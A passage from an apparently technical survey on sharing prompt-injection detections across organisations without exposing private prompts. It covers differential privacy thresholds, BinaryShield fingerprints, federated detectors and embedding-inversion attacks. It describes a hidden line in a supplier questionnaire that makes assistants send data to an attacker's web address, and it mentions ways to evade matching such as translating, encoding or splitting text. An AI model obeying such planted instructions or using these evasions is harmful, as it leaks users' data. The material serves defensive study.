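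*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) explains the check that each participant makes before sending data. The operator publishes the program and its hash for inspection, and the hardware then produces a statement of what it is running. If the statement matches the published hash, the participant can send its data. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) adds a service that holds the decryption keys and runs in the same kind of hardware. Participants attach a policy to their data that lists the programs allowed to process it. The key service gives keys only to those programs and tracks how much of the privacy budget they have used.

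Google runs such a system in production, as Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. In one application, a small language model inside the hardware reads transcripts from Google's Recorder app and assigns them to topics. The model handles one upload at a time, and the software clears its memory after each one. Analysts see only the number of transcripts per topic, with noise added.

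The main advantage for prompt logs is that the program can work with the full text. It could compare embeddings to recognise the rewordings of the questionnaire's hidden line, without slow cryptographic fuzzy matching.

In return, participants have to trust the hardware. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of encrypted data or a program's running time. Researchers have also broken the hardware itself, extracting secret keys from Intel and AMD systems in *TEE.fail*. According to SecurityWeek, this attack requires physical access to the machine, which a data centre operator has. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation-signing keys on one generation of AMD server processors.

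### What differential privacy promises

All four techniques leave open how much the result itself should reveal. A release is differentially private if it would be almost as likely with one participant's data left out. Rogers (2023), in *A Unifying Privacy Analysis Framework for Unknown Domain Algorithms in Differential Privacy*, gives the usual definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in whether they include one participant's records, and any set S of possible results. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

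Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr means probability and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. Including the bank's records can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and about 20 times as likely when ε is 3. The small number δ (delta), such as one in a million, allows for rare results that exceed this limit. The guarantee holds even against someone who knows every other participant's data.

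Randomised response is a simple way to achieve differential privacy. Each participant answers a yes-or-no question but flips the answer with a probability p of less than one half. The privacy budget is then ε = ln((1 − p)/p). Nobody can be sure that a given answer is true, but an analyst who knows p can correct the total for the flips. BinaryShield applies the same idea when it randomly flips bits in its fingerprints.

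When participants randomly flip their answers to protect privacy, strong protection needs a very large number of participants. In an example from Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, a phone maker wants to know how many of a million phones have a sensitive app, and 1% of them do. If each phone flips its answer 49% of the time, epsilon is only 0.04, but about a third of the time the company will wrongly conclude that no phone has the app.

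### Local noise and central noise

In randomised response, each participant adds local noise by randomly altering its own answer before sending it. Central noise is added to the total instead. The Laplace mechanism, for example, draws a random number from a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak at zero and adds it to the count. If each organisation can change the count by at most one, the noise needs a scale of 1/ε.

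The difference between local and central noise matters a great deal with only 40 organisations. Suppose six of them have seen an item. At epsilon 1, the estimated count has a standard deviation of about 6 with local noise, so the analyst can hardly tell six from zero. With central noise, the standard deviation is about 1.4. At epsilon 3, it is 1.5 with local noise and 0.5 with central noise.

Central noise is more accurate, but it requires trusting someone with the exact total. Secure aggregation can remove that need. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that each of the two servers add noise to its own share of the total, so that one honest server is enough to guarantee privacy. A program in attested hardware could also add the noise before anyone sees the result.

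### Protecting a prompt, a user or an organisation

The definition covers one participant's records, so a designer has to decide what counts as a participant. If each prompt counts as one, a user who writes 20 prompts about an illness gets a much weaker guarantee for the whole set. With simple accounting, a budget of 1 per prompt adds up to 20 for that user. Google's system protects one upload, and Cheu and colleagues plan to let its users choose a larger unit, such as everything one person sends in a week.

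Protecting a whole organisation is harder still. Suppose 20 employees at the bank open the questionnaire. If each prompt counts separately, the bank alone contributes 20 reports, which may be enough to release the web address even if nobody else received it. The release would satisfy the guarantee for each prompt but still reveal that somebody had attacked the bank. In a scheme between organisations, the bank would probably want its whole log to count as one participant, and the calculations below count it that way.

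### Privacy budgets add up

If two releases use the same participants' data, with privacy budgets (epsilon) of 1 and 2, their combined epsilon is at most 3, and their deltas add up in the same way. A weekly release at epsilon 1 would reach a total of 52 after a year, which gives no meaningful protection.

Rogers uses a tighter accounting method that helps when the individual budgets are small. With it, 52 releases at epsilon 0.1 add up to a total epsilon of about 4.1 instead of 5.2, with a delta of one in a million. Rogers also describes a scheme that counts only the returned results against the budget. However, an empty answer counts as one result, so a weekly check that finds nothing still uses some of the budget.

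### The release threshold for forty deployments

Suppose the 40 organisations want to discover hostile web addresses that nobody has announced. Each may report one address. A program counts the reports, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each count and releases only the addresses whose noisy count is above a threshold T. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) traces this method to research from 2009 on publishing search queries.

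The threshold is necessary because adding noise to an item's count does not hide the item's name. Rogers gives the example of a list of common words from an email program that includes "RyanRogersSSN123456789". The string's presence in the list violates someone's privacy, whatever its count.

To find the right threshold, take an address that only the bank has reported. Without the bank's report, the address could not appear at all. With it, the true count is 1, so the address comes out only if the noise is greater than T − 1. For Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, the probability of this is ½e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting that equal to δ and solving for T gives

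T = 1 + (1/ε) ln(1/(2δ))

With a delta of one in a million, the logarithm is about 13.1. The threshold is therefore about 14.1 at epsilon 1 and 5.4 at epsilon 3.

| Organisations that report the address | Chance of release at epsilon 1 | Chance of release at epsilon 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 18,000 | 16% |
| 6 | 1 in 6,700 | 92% |
| 15 | 79% | Almost certain |

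If a campaign reaches six deployments, its address thus normally stays hidden at epsilon 1 and is usually released at epsilon 3. However, the clinic did not log the address, so at most five of the six organisations could report it, and the chance of release at epsilon 3 falls to 16%. If organisations report only confirmed attacks, only the bank reports the address, and it stays hidden at either setting.

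Better noise would not solve the problem at ε = 1. By definition, one more report can raise the chance of release to at most e^ε times its previous value, plus δ. Starting from zero, six reports can therefore raise it to at most about 1 in 4,300. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* reports that researchers have already proved which rule gives the highest chance of release when each participant reports one item.

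The threshold rises quickly if organisations report more than one item. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) states the general problem, in which each participant holds a set of items and the aim is to release as many of them as possible. If each organisation reports k items under the same total privacy budget, the noise must be k times as large. Each organisation also has k chances to expose something that only it has seen, so each item may use only δ/k. The threshold becomes T = 1 + (k/ε) ln(k/(2δ)).

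| Items per organisation | Threshold at epsilon 1 | Threshold at epsilon 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 29 | 10 |
| 5 | 75 | 26 |
| 10 | 155 | 52 |

If each organisation reports ten items, both thresholds exceed the number of organisations, so even an address that all 40 reported would normally stay hidden. Gaussian (bell-curve) noise allows lower thresholds for long lists. Under Rogers's formulas, it reduces the threshold for ten items at epsilon 3 from 52 to about 33, which is still most of the group. Repeated releases raise the threshold just as longer lists do. Reporting one item a week for a year within a total epsilon budget of 3 would require a threshold of almost 300 under the Laplace formula.

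STAR avoids these high thresholds because it adds no noise. With a threshold of five, it would release the address as soon as five organisations had reported it. Its protection depends on the reports being genuine, because an attacker who can submit four fake reports needs only one real one. Cheu and colleagues make the same objection to minimum group sizes and consider them suitable only when participants trust whoever runs the system. That may be a reasonable assumption for 40 organisations that know each other, and an exact threshold would then be much more useful than differential privacy at epsilon 1.

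### Attacks that only one organisation sees

These tools cannot distinguish a targeted attack that reaches one organisation from a private prompt that one user wrote. Both have a count of one, and the noise and threshold do not depend on what the text means, so the guarantee that protects the user also hides the attack.

If only the bank holds an item, the chance of releasing it without the bank's data is zero. By the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the chance with the bank's data is then at most e^ε × 0 + δ, which is δ. A designer can raise δ to release more attacks that only one participant has seen, but private prompts would be released at the same higher rate. Exact thresholds also miss such attacks, since lowering the threshold to one would reveal everything.

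### Treating flagged prompts differently

One reply is that organisations could keep the full guarantee for ordinary prompts and share those that a detector or an analyst has flagged as attacks. An attacker has little claim to secrecy for an injection, and the bank could share its confirmed case on day 2 without waiting for five others to report the same thing.

If the bank discloses the address, the remaining task also becomes much easier. The threshold was necessary only because the address was secret. Once the others know it, they can search their logs and release a noisy count without a threshold. At epsilon 1, that count would be within two of the true figure about 86% of the time.

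The reply holds only if the flags are accurate. In the earlier example, about 98% of the flagged prompts were innocent, so exempting every flagged prompt would mostly remove protection from ordinary users.

It also assumes that the organisation can separate the attacker's words from the user's question and files in the same record. Sharing only the web address would avoid most of this problem, but sharing a fingerprint of the whole prompt would not. Flags can also leak information, because a detector trained on other users' prompts may reveal something about those prompts when it flags a text.

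Someone has to recognise an attack before anyone can share it, so an exemption for flagged prompts would not have helped the other organisations until the bank's analyst confirmed her case.

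## Experiments on matching and detecting attacks without sharing prompts

Once the bank's analyst has confirmed the injection, the other organisations need to recognise reworded copies of it without seeing her text. Cryptographic fuzzy matching is slow, and exact matching would find the web address but not the hidden line. Researchers have therefore tested less formal methods. Some compare noisy fingerprints of prompts, and others train a shared detector without pooling the prompts. A few experiments test detectors that use only numbers, such as message counts and retries. All of them used public, hand-collected or machine-generated data, so none shows how a method performs on the live logs of separate deployments.

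### How BinaryShield makes and matches a fingerprint

BinaryShield, Microsoft's fingerprint design, comes closest to solving the bank's problem. Gill and colleagues designed it for separate services within one company or separate customers of one cloud provider, but forty independent organisations could follow the same steps.

1. The bank runs the flagged prompt through Presidio, an open-source redaction tool.
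2. A language model turns the redacted text into an embedding. ModernBERT, the model in the main tests, produces 768 numbers.
3. The software keeps only the sign of each number, as a single bit.
4. It flips each bit at random with probability 1/(1 + e^α), where α (alpha) is the privacy budget for a single bit.
5. The bank adds metadata and broadcasts the result.
6. Each recipient has already fingerprinted its own log in the same way. It counts the positions at which the bank's code differs from each of its own, a number known as the Hamming distance, and treats every code within a set distance as a match.
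7. Each recipient sends back only its number of matches.

Matching can survive the random flips because they largely average out over 768 bits. For illustration, take a reworded copy whose signs differ from the original's at 100 positions, and an unrelated prompt whose signs differ at 384, or half of them. Once both sides have flipped their bits, the expected distances from the original are as follows:

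| Budget per bit | Bits flipped | Identical text | Reworded copy | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 378 | 380 | 384 |
| 1 | 27% | 302 | 323 | 384 |
| 2 | 12% | 161 | 219 | 384 |

Each of these figures varies by about 11 to 14 positions by chance. At a budget of 2, the reworded copy and the unrelated prompt are 165 positions apart, so they are easy to distinguish. At a budget of 0.25, they are four positions apart, which is well within the random variation.

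A recipient could remove half the noise by not flipping the bits in its own log, since those codes never leave the organisation. Flipping is more useful to an organisation that wants to keep fingerprints instead of text. If the clinic had stored a 96-byte fingerprint of each prompt on arrival, it could have searched for the bank's injection later without keeping any patient's words.

### Recognising reworded attacks

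Gill and colleagues first tested whether a fingerprint still matches after someone rewrites the attack. They took real attack prompts from a public collection and had OpenAI's GPT-4o either replace between one and 20 words with synonyms or paraphrase the whole prompt while keeping the attack's purpose. As non-matches, they used an equal number of pairs of unrelated benign prompts.

The comparison method was SimHash, an older way of finding near-duplicate texts. SimHash turns each word into a string of bits and takes a majority vote at each position, so changing a few words changes few of the final bits. Because it compares words rather than meaning, it can miss texts that express the same idea in different words.

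Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true pairs that the method finds. The F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. Gill and colleagues set the budget at 2 per bit.

| Change to the attack | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words replaced | SimHash | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 20 words replaced | BinaryShield | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
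| Full paraphrase | SimHash | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Full paraphrase | BinaryShield | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

BinaryShield and SimHash were both nearly perfect when up to ten words were replaced. BinaryShield did clearly better only on full paraphrases, which is the case that matters for the questionnaire. Its lead may come partly from its longer codes, which had 768 bits compared with SimHash's 64. A fairer test would use codes of the same length.

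The paraphrases were also fairly easy to match because GPT-4o was instructed to preserve the attack's intent and every prompt was in English. An attacker who wants to avoid a match could translate the text, encode it or split it up, as the publisher of the fake advertisement for military-style glasses did.

A bigger gap is that the test prompts were complete attacks, taken from a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that users type to make a model break its own rules. In the supplier questionnaire, one hostile line sits among pages of ordinary questions, so an embedding of the whole document would mostly reflect the ordinary questions. The document's fingerprint might then be closer to that of the supplier's genuine questionnaire than to that of a different document containing the same hidden line. Deployments could split documents into passages and fingerprint each one, but a document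 of 30 passages would have 30 chances to produce a false match. Gill and colleagues did not test either approach on documents with hidden attacks.

### Searching a log of 100,000 prompts

Attacks are rare in real logs, so Gill and colleagues ran a second test with far more benign text. They mixed a fixed set of attack prompts into WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and varied the total from 10,000 to 100,000 entries. They then used each attack as a query and checked whether its counterpart was among the closest entries. They also switched to a larger OpenAI embedding model, and their storage figures imply that the fingerprints grew from 768 to 3,072 bits.

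With 100,000 entries and a budget of 2 per bit, fingerprints ranked the right entry first for 79.2% of queries, compared with 85.3% for plain embeddings, which lack the fingerprints' protection. The right entry was among the first five for 92.9% of queries with fingerprints and 96.5% with embeddings. On WildJailbreak, another public collection of attacks, fingerprints ranked the right entry first for 93.8% of queries, compared with 99.3% for embeddings.

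More noise quickly reduces accuracy. These are the results for a log of 50,000 entries:

| Budget per bit | Right entry first | Right entry in first five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | Not reported |
| 0.75 | 14% | 26% |
| 1 | 44% | 65% |
| 1.25 | 62% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 90% |
| Plain embeddings | 86% | 97% |

The fingerprints were also 38 times faster to search. Running 968 queries against 100,000 entries took 0.38 seconds, compared with 14.5 seconds for embeddings. Even so, the embeddings took only 15 milliseconds per query, which would be fast enough for an analyst following up one confirmed attack. Speed and storage matter more for a company that handles billions of prompts. Gill and colleagues estimate that a service with ten million prompts a day would need 111 GB to keep a month of fingerprints and 7.1 TB to keep the embeddings. The embedding figure assumes 64-bit numbers and would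 halve with the more common 32-bit format.

### How many innocent prompts would match

The retrieval test ranks the entries in a log, whereas in BinaryShield's protocol a recipient reports how many of its codes fall within the threshold. The right entry can be the closest while thousands of harmless prompts also fall within the threshold. A top-five score doesn't measure these false matches because it covers only the five closest entries. The log in the test also always contained the attack, but most of the forty organisations never received the questionnaire, so the closest entry in their logs is always a harmless prompt.

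Gill and colleagues do not estimate the number of false matches in a full log, but their first test allows a rough calculation. With equal numbers of true pairs and benign pairs, the false-match rate is recall × (1 − precision)/precision. For paraphrases this is 0.95 × 0.08/0.92, or about 8%. If the same rate held in a log of 100,000 benign prompts, each query would produce about 8,000 false matches. An organisation that had received one copy of the injection would then report 8,001 matches and one that had received none would report 8,000, a difference too small to tell them apart.

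Other settings would reduce the number of false matches but not solve the problem. Judging by the published error counts, the test had roughly 1,000 pairs of each kind. With the budget raised to 3 per bit, 36 benign pairs matched, or about 4%. When the attacker had replaced only ten words, four benign pairs matched at a stricter threshold of 276 positions. That is 0.4%, which is still 400 per 100,000.

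The estimate of 8,000 could easily be too high. It comes from comparing benign prompts with each other, whereas the bank would compare an attack with benign prompts, and a long jailbreak may resemble ordinary questions less than they resemble each other. The retrieval results support this. Increasing the log from 10,000 to 100,000 entries lowered the share of correct first results by only 1.9 percentage points. If benign prompts had caused most of the errors, the share should have fallen much further, so most of the wrong results were probably other attacks. The larger embedding model may also separate texts better, so the two tests are not directly comparable.

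On the other hand, the estimate could be too low for some organisations. A security firm's staff often discuss attacks, and a bank's help desk may receive many nearly identical requests. Neither test included benign prompts chosen because they resemble attacks.

An analyst who can check ten matches per query in a log of 100,000 needs a false-match rate of about 1 in 10,000. A test with 1,000 benign pairs is too small to confirm such a rate. Even if it had produced no false matches, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 300 false matches per query. Testing a fixed threshold against all of WildChat would show whether the rate is low enough, and the data for this already exists.

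Metadata might reduce the number of false matches. Gill and colleagues suggest giving more weight to matches in which, for example, both services used an email tool. They could not test this because no public dataset contains such metadata. If using metadata removed 95% of 8,000 false matches, 400 would remain.

### The privacy guarantee for a whole fingerprint

Randomly flipping bits gives each bit differential privacy, and the total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for each bit. Gill and colleagues report the budget per bit but not the total. At 2 per bit, the total is 1,536 for a 768-bit fingerprint and 6,144 for the 3,072-bit fingerprints in the retrieval test.

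These totals make the formal guarantee nearly meaningless. A total budget of 3 allows one input to make a result about 20 times as likely as another, and a budget of 1,536 allows a factor of e^1,536, a number with 668 digits. That limit applies to two prompts with opposite signs at every position, but the guarantee is little stronger for more similar prompts. If their signs differ at 100 positions, the budget is still 200.

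Lowering the total to 3 would require a budget of about 0.004 per bit. The software would then flip 49.9% of the bits, leaving almost pure noise. In the retrieval test, matching had already failed completely at 0.1 per bit.

BinaryShield's privacy therefore depends on how hard it is to reconstruct the text from the code. Gill and colleagues argue that discarding the size of each number makes reconstruction much harder, and that the flips make it practically impossible. Both steps destroy information, but the researchers did not test these claims by trying to reconstruct prompts. They did check that the software flips as many bits as the formula predicts, which shows only that the noise works as designed.

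Useful matching also limits privacy, because a code that helps the insurer recognise a reworded injection helps anyone who holds it check a guess about what the original prompt said. This matters little for a confirmed attack, but it matters a great deal if a detector mistakenly flagged the nurse's message about halving a dose.

### How much a match could add

Accurate matching adds little if the recipients' own filters already catch the attack. A side experiment by Gill and colleagues suggests how much it could add. They ran 500 original attacks and their paraphrases through a filter based on Microsoft's commercial detector, Azure Prompt Shields. The filter caught 80.4% of the originals and 78.0% of the paraphrases. They take the similar rates as evidence that the paraphrases are still genuine attacks, although a filter can also catch prompts that would not work on a model.

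The same figures can be used to estimate how much recall sharing would add. If one service receives the original and another receives the paraphrase, sharing helps when the first service catches its copy, the second misses its own, and the fingerprints match. If these events were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.804 × 0.22 × 0.95, or about 17%, which would raise recall at the second service from 78% to about 95%.

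The true gain is probably smaller, because two services with the same filter tend to miss the same attacks, and neither can share an attack that both missed. Deployments with different detectors, or with analysts who review different kinds of cases, would gain more from sharing.

The potential gain from sharing also depends on the type of attack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the pattern rules of prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on 8,276 attack prompts from three external benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections. Sharing could therefore help most with injections like the one in the questionnaire, a type that BinaryShield's tests did not include.

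### Training a shared detector by federated averaging

Fingerprints help organisations find copies of a known attack, whereas a shared detector could also recognise new ones. The usual method of federated learning, federated averaging, works in rounds:

1. A server sends the current detector to every participant.
2. Each participant trains it further on its own labelled prompts.
3. Each participant returns the adjusted parameters, which are the numbers that determine the detector's decisions.
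4. The server averages the parameters and sends out the new detector.

If three participants return 0.2, 1.1 and 1.3 for the same parameter, the new value is their average, about 0.87. Many systems give more weight to participants with more data.

Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, applied this method to 509 prompts labelled as benign or malicious. A small language model turned each prompt into an embedding, and logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, learned to separate the two classes. Jayathilaka kept 102 prompts for testing, half of them malicious, and divided the other 407 among three simulated participants. The split was deliberately uneven, with about 90% of the first participant's prompts benign and about 90% of the third's malicious.

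After ten rounds, the federated detector classified all 102 test prompts correctly, as did a detector trained on the pooled data. Jayathilaka concludes that federation caused no loss of accuracy, but acknowledges that the perfect scores reflect a small, controlled dataset.

The test was too small to reliably show such a loss. If the federated detector's true accuracy were 98%, it would still have about a one in eight chance of getting all 102 prompts right. Its false-alarm rate is even less certain, because only 51 of the prompts were benign. A detector that wrongly flags almost 6% of benign prompts has a 5% chance of flagging none of the 51. In a deployment with 100,000 prompts a day, that detector would raise nearly 6,000 false alarms daily.

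The perfect scores also don't show that federation helped, because Jayathilaka does not report how well each participant's own detector would have done without the others. If one of them could also score 100%, there was no reason to share anything. The last nine of the ten rounds may also have changed nothing. Regularised logistic regression has a single best solution for any given dataset, so if Jayathilaka's participants trained to completion in each round, they reached the same result every time, wherever they started.

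Munirathinam's results show that a detector with a perfect benchmark score can miss every attack in new documents. The detector, part of prompt-shield, looks for abrupt changes in writing style within a document. Its F1 score was 1.000 on a synthetic benchmark released with the research, but 0.000 on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections. A combination of this detector, a text-matching method and the pattern rules found 22 of the 30. The combination's F1 score of 0.815 implies that it also flagged two of the 20 clean documents.

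### A larger test with teams of agents

*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more informative experiment. Its detector, FGLGuard, monitors teams of agents that send each other messages. It represents each task as a network, with agents as points and messages as links, so it can account for which agents influenced which. Four simulated organisations train FGLGuard together.

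Yu and colleagues used three main benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench provided 2,000 tasks that a team of four agents carried out, and R-Judge provided 568 records of agents at work. Both cover unsafe behaviour in general, while AgentDojo specifically covers injections hidden in the results that tools return to an agent.

The table shows each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unsafe task a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

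| How the detector was trained | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| On outside data only | 0.512 | 0.630 | 0.605 |
| By each organisation alone | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.584 |
| On pooled records | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.676 |
| By federated averaging | 0.705 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| FGLGuard | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.680 |

The comparison with organisations working alone, which Jayathilaka's study lacks, shows a clear benefit from federation. The apparent advantage over pooled training is less certain, because the federated organisations have no information that the pooled detector lacks, and the pooled detector in the table also processes the agents' messages slightly differently. In a separate test, each organisation held a different kind of data, and Yu and colleagues trained both versions on the same balanced mixture. The two differed by at most 0.03, and pooled training was ahead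 on AgentDojo. It seems safer to conclude that federated training performed about as well as pooled training than that it performed better.

Federated training did much worse than pooled training when the organisations' data differed sharply. In the most extreme test, two of the four organisations had no unsafe examples. Plain federated averaging fell to 0.522 on Agent-SafetyBench, hardly better than guessing, while pooled training stayed at about 0.70. FGLGuard, which adds a penalty to stop each organisation's detector from moving too far from the shared one, reached 0.578. This matters for the forty organisations because most of them have probably never confirmed an injection and would have only benign examples to train on.

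Yu and colleagues also measured whether the detector stopped attacks. On AgentDojo, unprotected agents carried out the attacker's instruction in 40.1% of attempts. Detectors that organisations had trained alone reduced this to 31.7% on average, pooled training to 26.2% and FGLGuard to 23.0%. The drop from 31.7% to 23.0% is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring detection value, but it comes from a single run. The separate detectors also varied widely, from 15.9% to 39.8%, and the one at 15.9% may have blocked almost everything, including harmless input.

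FGLGuard's false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary traffic. Yu and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that it wrongly flags at most 10% of safe tasks. In one test with uneven data, only 5% of the tasks were unsafe, and the detector found 22% of them at that threshold. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would catch 11 of the 50 unsafe ones and could wrongly flag up to 95 safe ones. Real injections are probably much rarer than one in 20, which would make the ratio of false alarms to correct detections worse.

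The labels are another weak point. An automated judge decided which Agent-SafetyBench tasks were unsafe, and when Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 check its decisions, the two agreed only moderately. A detector trained on such labels partly learns the judge's mistakes, and each organisation in a real scheme might use a different judge.

A trained detector also works poorly for organisations that did not help train it. Detectors trained on one kind of data averaged between 0.537 and 0.573 on the others. The clinic could not download the group's detector and expect it to work. It would have to train on its own records, which it doesn't keep, or on each request as it arrives.

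### Detection from telemetry alone

A detector that never needs stored text would be very useful to organisations like the clinic. Telemetry here means numerical information about an interaction, such as its length, the number of retries and the order of tool calls. Most telemetry raises fewer privacy concerns than text, and a deployment with content logging switched off may already record some of it.

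*Can Prompt Injection Be Detected Without Storing Conversation Logs?* by DeepHub IMBA summarises an experiment in which a system reads each message once, calculates 28 numbers and deletes the text. Seventeen of the numbers depend on the message's content, such as how closely it resembles known jailbreaks. The other 11 describe only the course of the conversation. A detector that used all 28 numbers had an F1 score of 0.982, and one that used only those 11 scored 0.968.

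The evidence that the loss is only 1.4 points is weak. A language model generated all the conversations from eight scenarios, five of them attacks. Some of the attack scenarios were almost defined by the behaviour that the text-free numbers measure, such as repeated attempts after a refusal or unusual chains of tool calls, so a detector using those numbers would be expected to find them.

A second summary, Data Party THU's *Can LLM Attack Detection Work Without Storing Any Conversation Text?*, gives the same scores but differs from the first on which version of the system is which. It also misreports the ratio of the two F1 scores (0.968 to 0.982, or about 98.5%) as the share of attacks that the text-free system detects. Because only second-hand accounts are available, the experiment is better treated as a lead than as a finding.

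Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, show how such a high score can arise by accident. They generated 7,525 conversations in which one model tried to lead another, step by step, into giving a forbidden answer. They converted the messages into embeddings and measured each conversation's path, including how far it moved and whether it turned back. A classifier using these measurements distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.991.

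The classifier had mostly learned to measure conversation length. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones always continued to the eight-turn limit. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Between 29% and 32% of the conversations that the classifier marked as successful attacks were successful, compared with 22% if it had marked every conversation.

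Ozmen and Majumdar compared successful attacks with failed ones, not with ordinary use, and their measurements required the text. Their warning still applies to the telemetry experiment, where total length and the growth of the prompts were among the most useful signals. If the simulated attacks were consistently longer or shorter than the benign conversations, a detector could score well from length alone. Repeating the test with conversations of equal length would show whether this happened.

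Even a reliable telemetry detector would probably miss the questionnaire, because the clinic's log showed only routine tool calls, with no retries, long conversation or unusual sequence. Telemetry is more promising for detecting persistent attackers who try many prompts in one session. It also cannot show that the bank and the insurer received the same text, so on its own it does little to reveal a campaign.

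### Detection by a provider that does not read the prompts

*RouteScan* (2026) describes a way for an outside regulator to check for harmful prompts without access to any text. The method applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks affects the graphics processors' workload, and the provider releases only summary measurements of that workload, taken while the model reads the prompt. A bank that uses the model through an API has no access to these measurements, but a provider that promises zero data retention could take them as it processes each request.

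*HE-Guardrail* (2026) hides the prompt from the provider as well. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. The provider runs the model on an encrypted prompt and compares the model's internal state with two patterns derived from sample prompts, one typical of harmful requests and one typical of jailbreaks. The system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak only if the internal state is similar enough to both patterns.

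That rule suits cases where users try to obtain forbidden content, but not the supplier questionnaire. Sending a summary to a web address is an ordinary request for an assistant with tools, and its wording need not resemble that of a harmful request. It is an attack because the instruction came from the supplier's document, not from the employee.

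## Experiments on recovering private text and poisoning shared signals

The matching and training experiments assumed that participants follow the protocol and that nobody tries to turn a shared signal back into text. Other researchers have tested attacks that break these assumptions. They have rebuilt prompts from embeddings, extracted medical details from supposedly anonymous summaries, and shown that one dishonest participant can corrupt text that a whole group shares. Most of these experiments used short texts or small datasets, so their success rates are better evidence that the attacks can work than of how often they would succeed in practice.

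### Rebuilding text from an embedding

An inversion model takes an embedding and produces a text that would have nearly the same embedding. The best-known method, Vec2Text, comes from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). It works by repeated correction:

1. The attacker trains a language model on public texts and their embeddings. This model makes a first guess at the hidden text.
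2. The software computes the embedding of the guess and compares it with the target embedding.
3. Another language model uses the difference to revise the guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the guess stops getting closer.

Attackers can recover short texts almost perfectly from their embeddings. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the original experiments and recovered 94% of 32-token passages exactly. With another embedding model and passages of about 81 tokens, they recovered only 8% exactly, though they got most of the individual words right.

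In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested Vec2Text on newer commercial embedding models. They used 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long, and counted a recovery as exact if it matched the original apart from capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health questions recovered | General instructions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
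| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Health questions may have been easier to recover because many follow set phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of…". Real clinical notes could give different results. But Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction, so an attacker who used more would probably recover more. Their exact-match figures also leave out inexact reconstructions, which can still reveal a diagnosis.

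Embeddings can leak even text without much meaning. Seputis and colleagues recovered 36% of weak passwords, such as "mafia4", and 4% of strong ones from the embeddings of an older OpenAI model. In that test the password was the whole text, whereas a developer's prompt would normally contain a password among many other words.

An embedding of the entire supplier questionnaire would therefore be hard to turn back into text. Splitting documents into passages might help deployments find the hidden line, but it would also produce the short texts that attackers recover best.

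Any participant in a scheme for sharing embeddings could try to reconstruct the others' text. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares reconstruction methods and finds that all of them require either the use of the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Participants would have the model, because they can compare embeddings only if they all use the same one. They may not have to train an inversion model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that works on any embedding model without separate training, and reports a leakage rate above 80% for sensitive information in emails from the energy company Enron.

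### Noise, rounding and one-bit fingerprints

In the original Vec2Text experiments, adding a little random noise to each number in an embedding cut the quality of the reconstructed text to 13% of its former level and reduced search quality by only 2%. This once looked like a simple defence, though the researchers warned that an attacker who trained on noisy embeddings might do better.

In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built an attack to recover text from noisy embeddings. Their software learns to remove the noise without clean examples, then passes the result to an inversion model. They measured success with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share.

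| Embeddings and attack | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No noise, ordinary Vec2Text | 0.63 |
| Noise, ordinary Vec2Text | 0.13 |
| Noise, Vec2Text retrained on noisy embeddings | 0.19 |
| Noise, Wang and colleagues' method | 0.49 |

The method did particularly well on a collection of toxic prompts, with a BLEU score of 0.72 with noise and 0.81 without it. Those prompts were short, about 22 to 30 tokens, but they resemble the contents of a security log more than most test data does.

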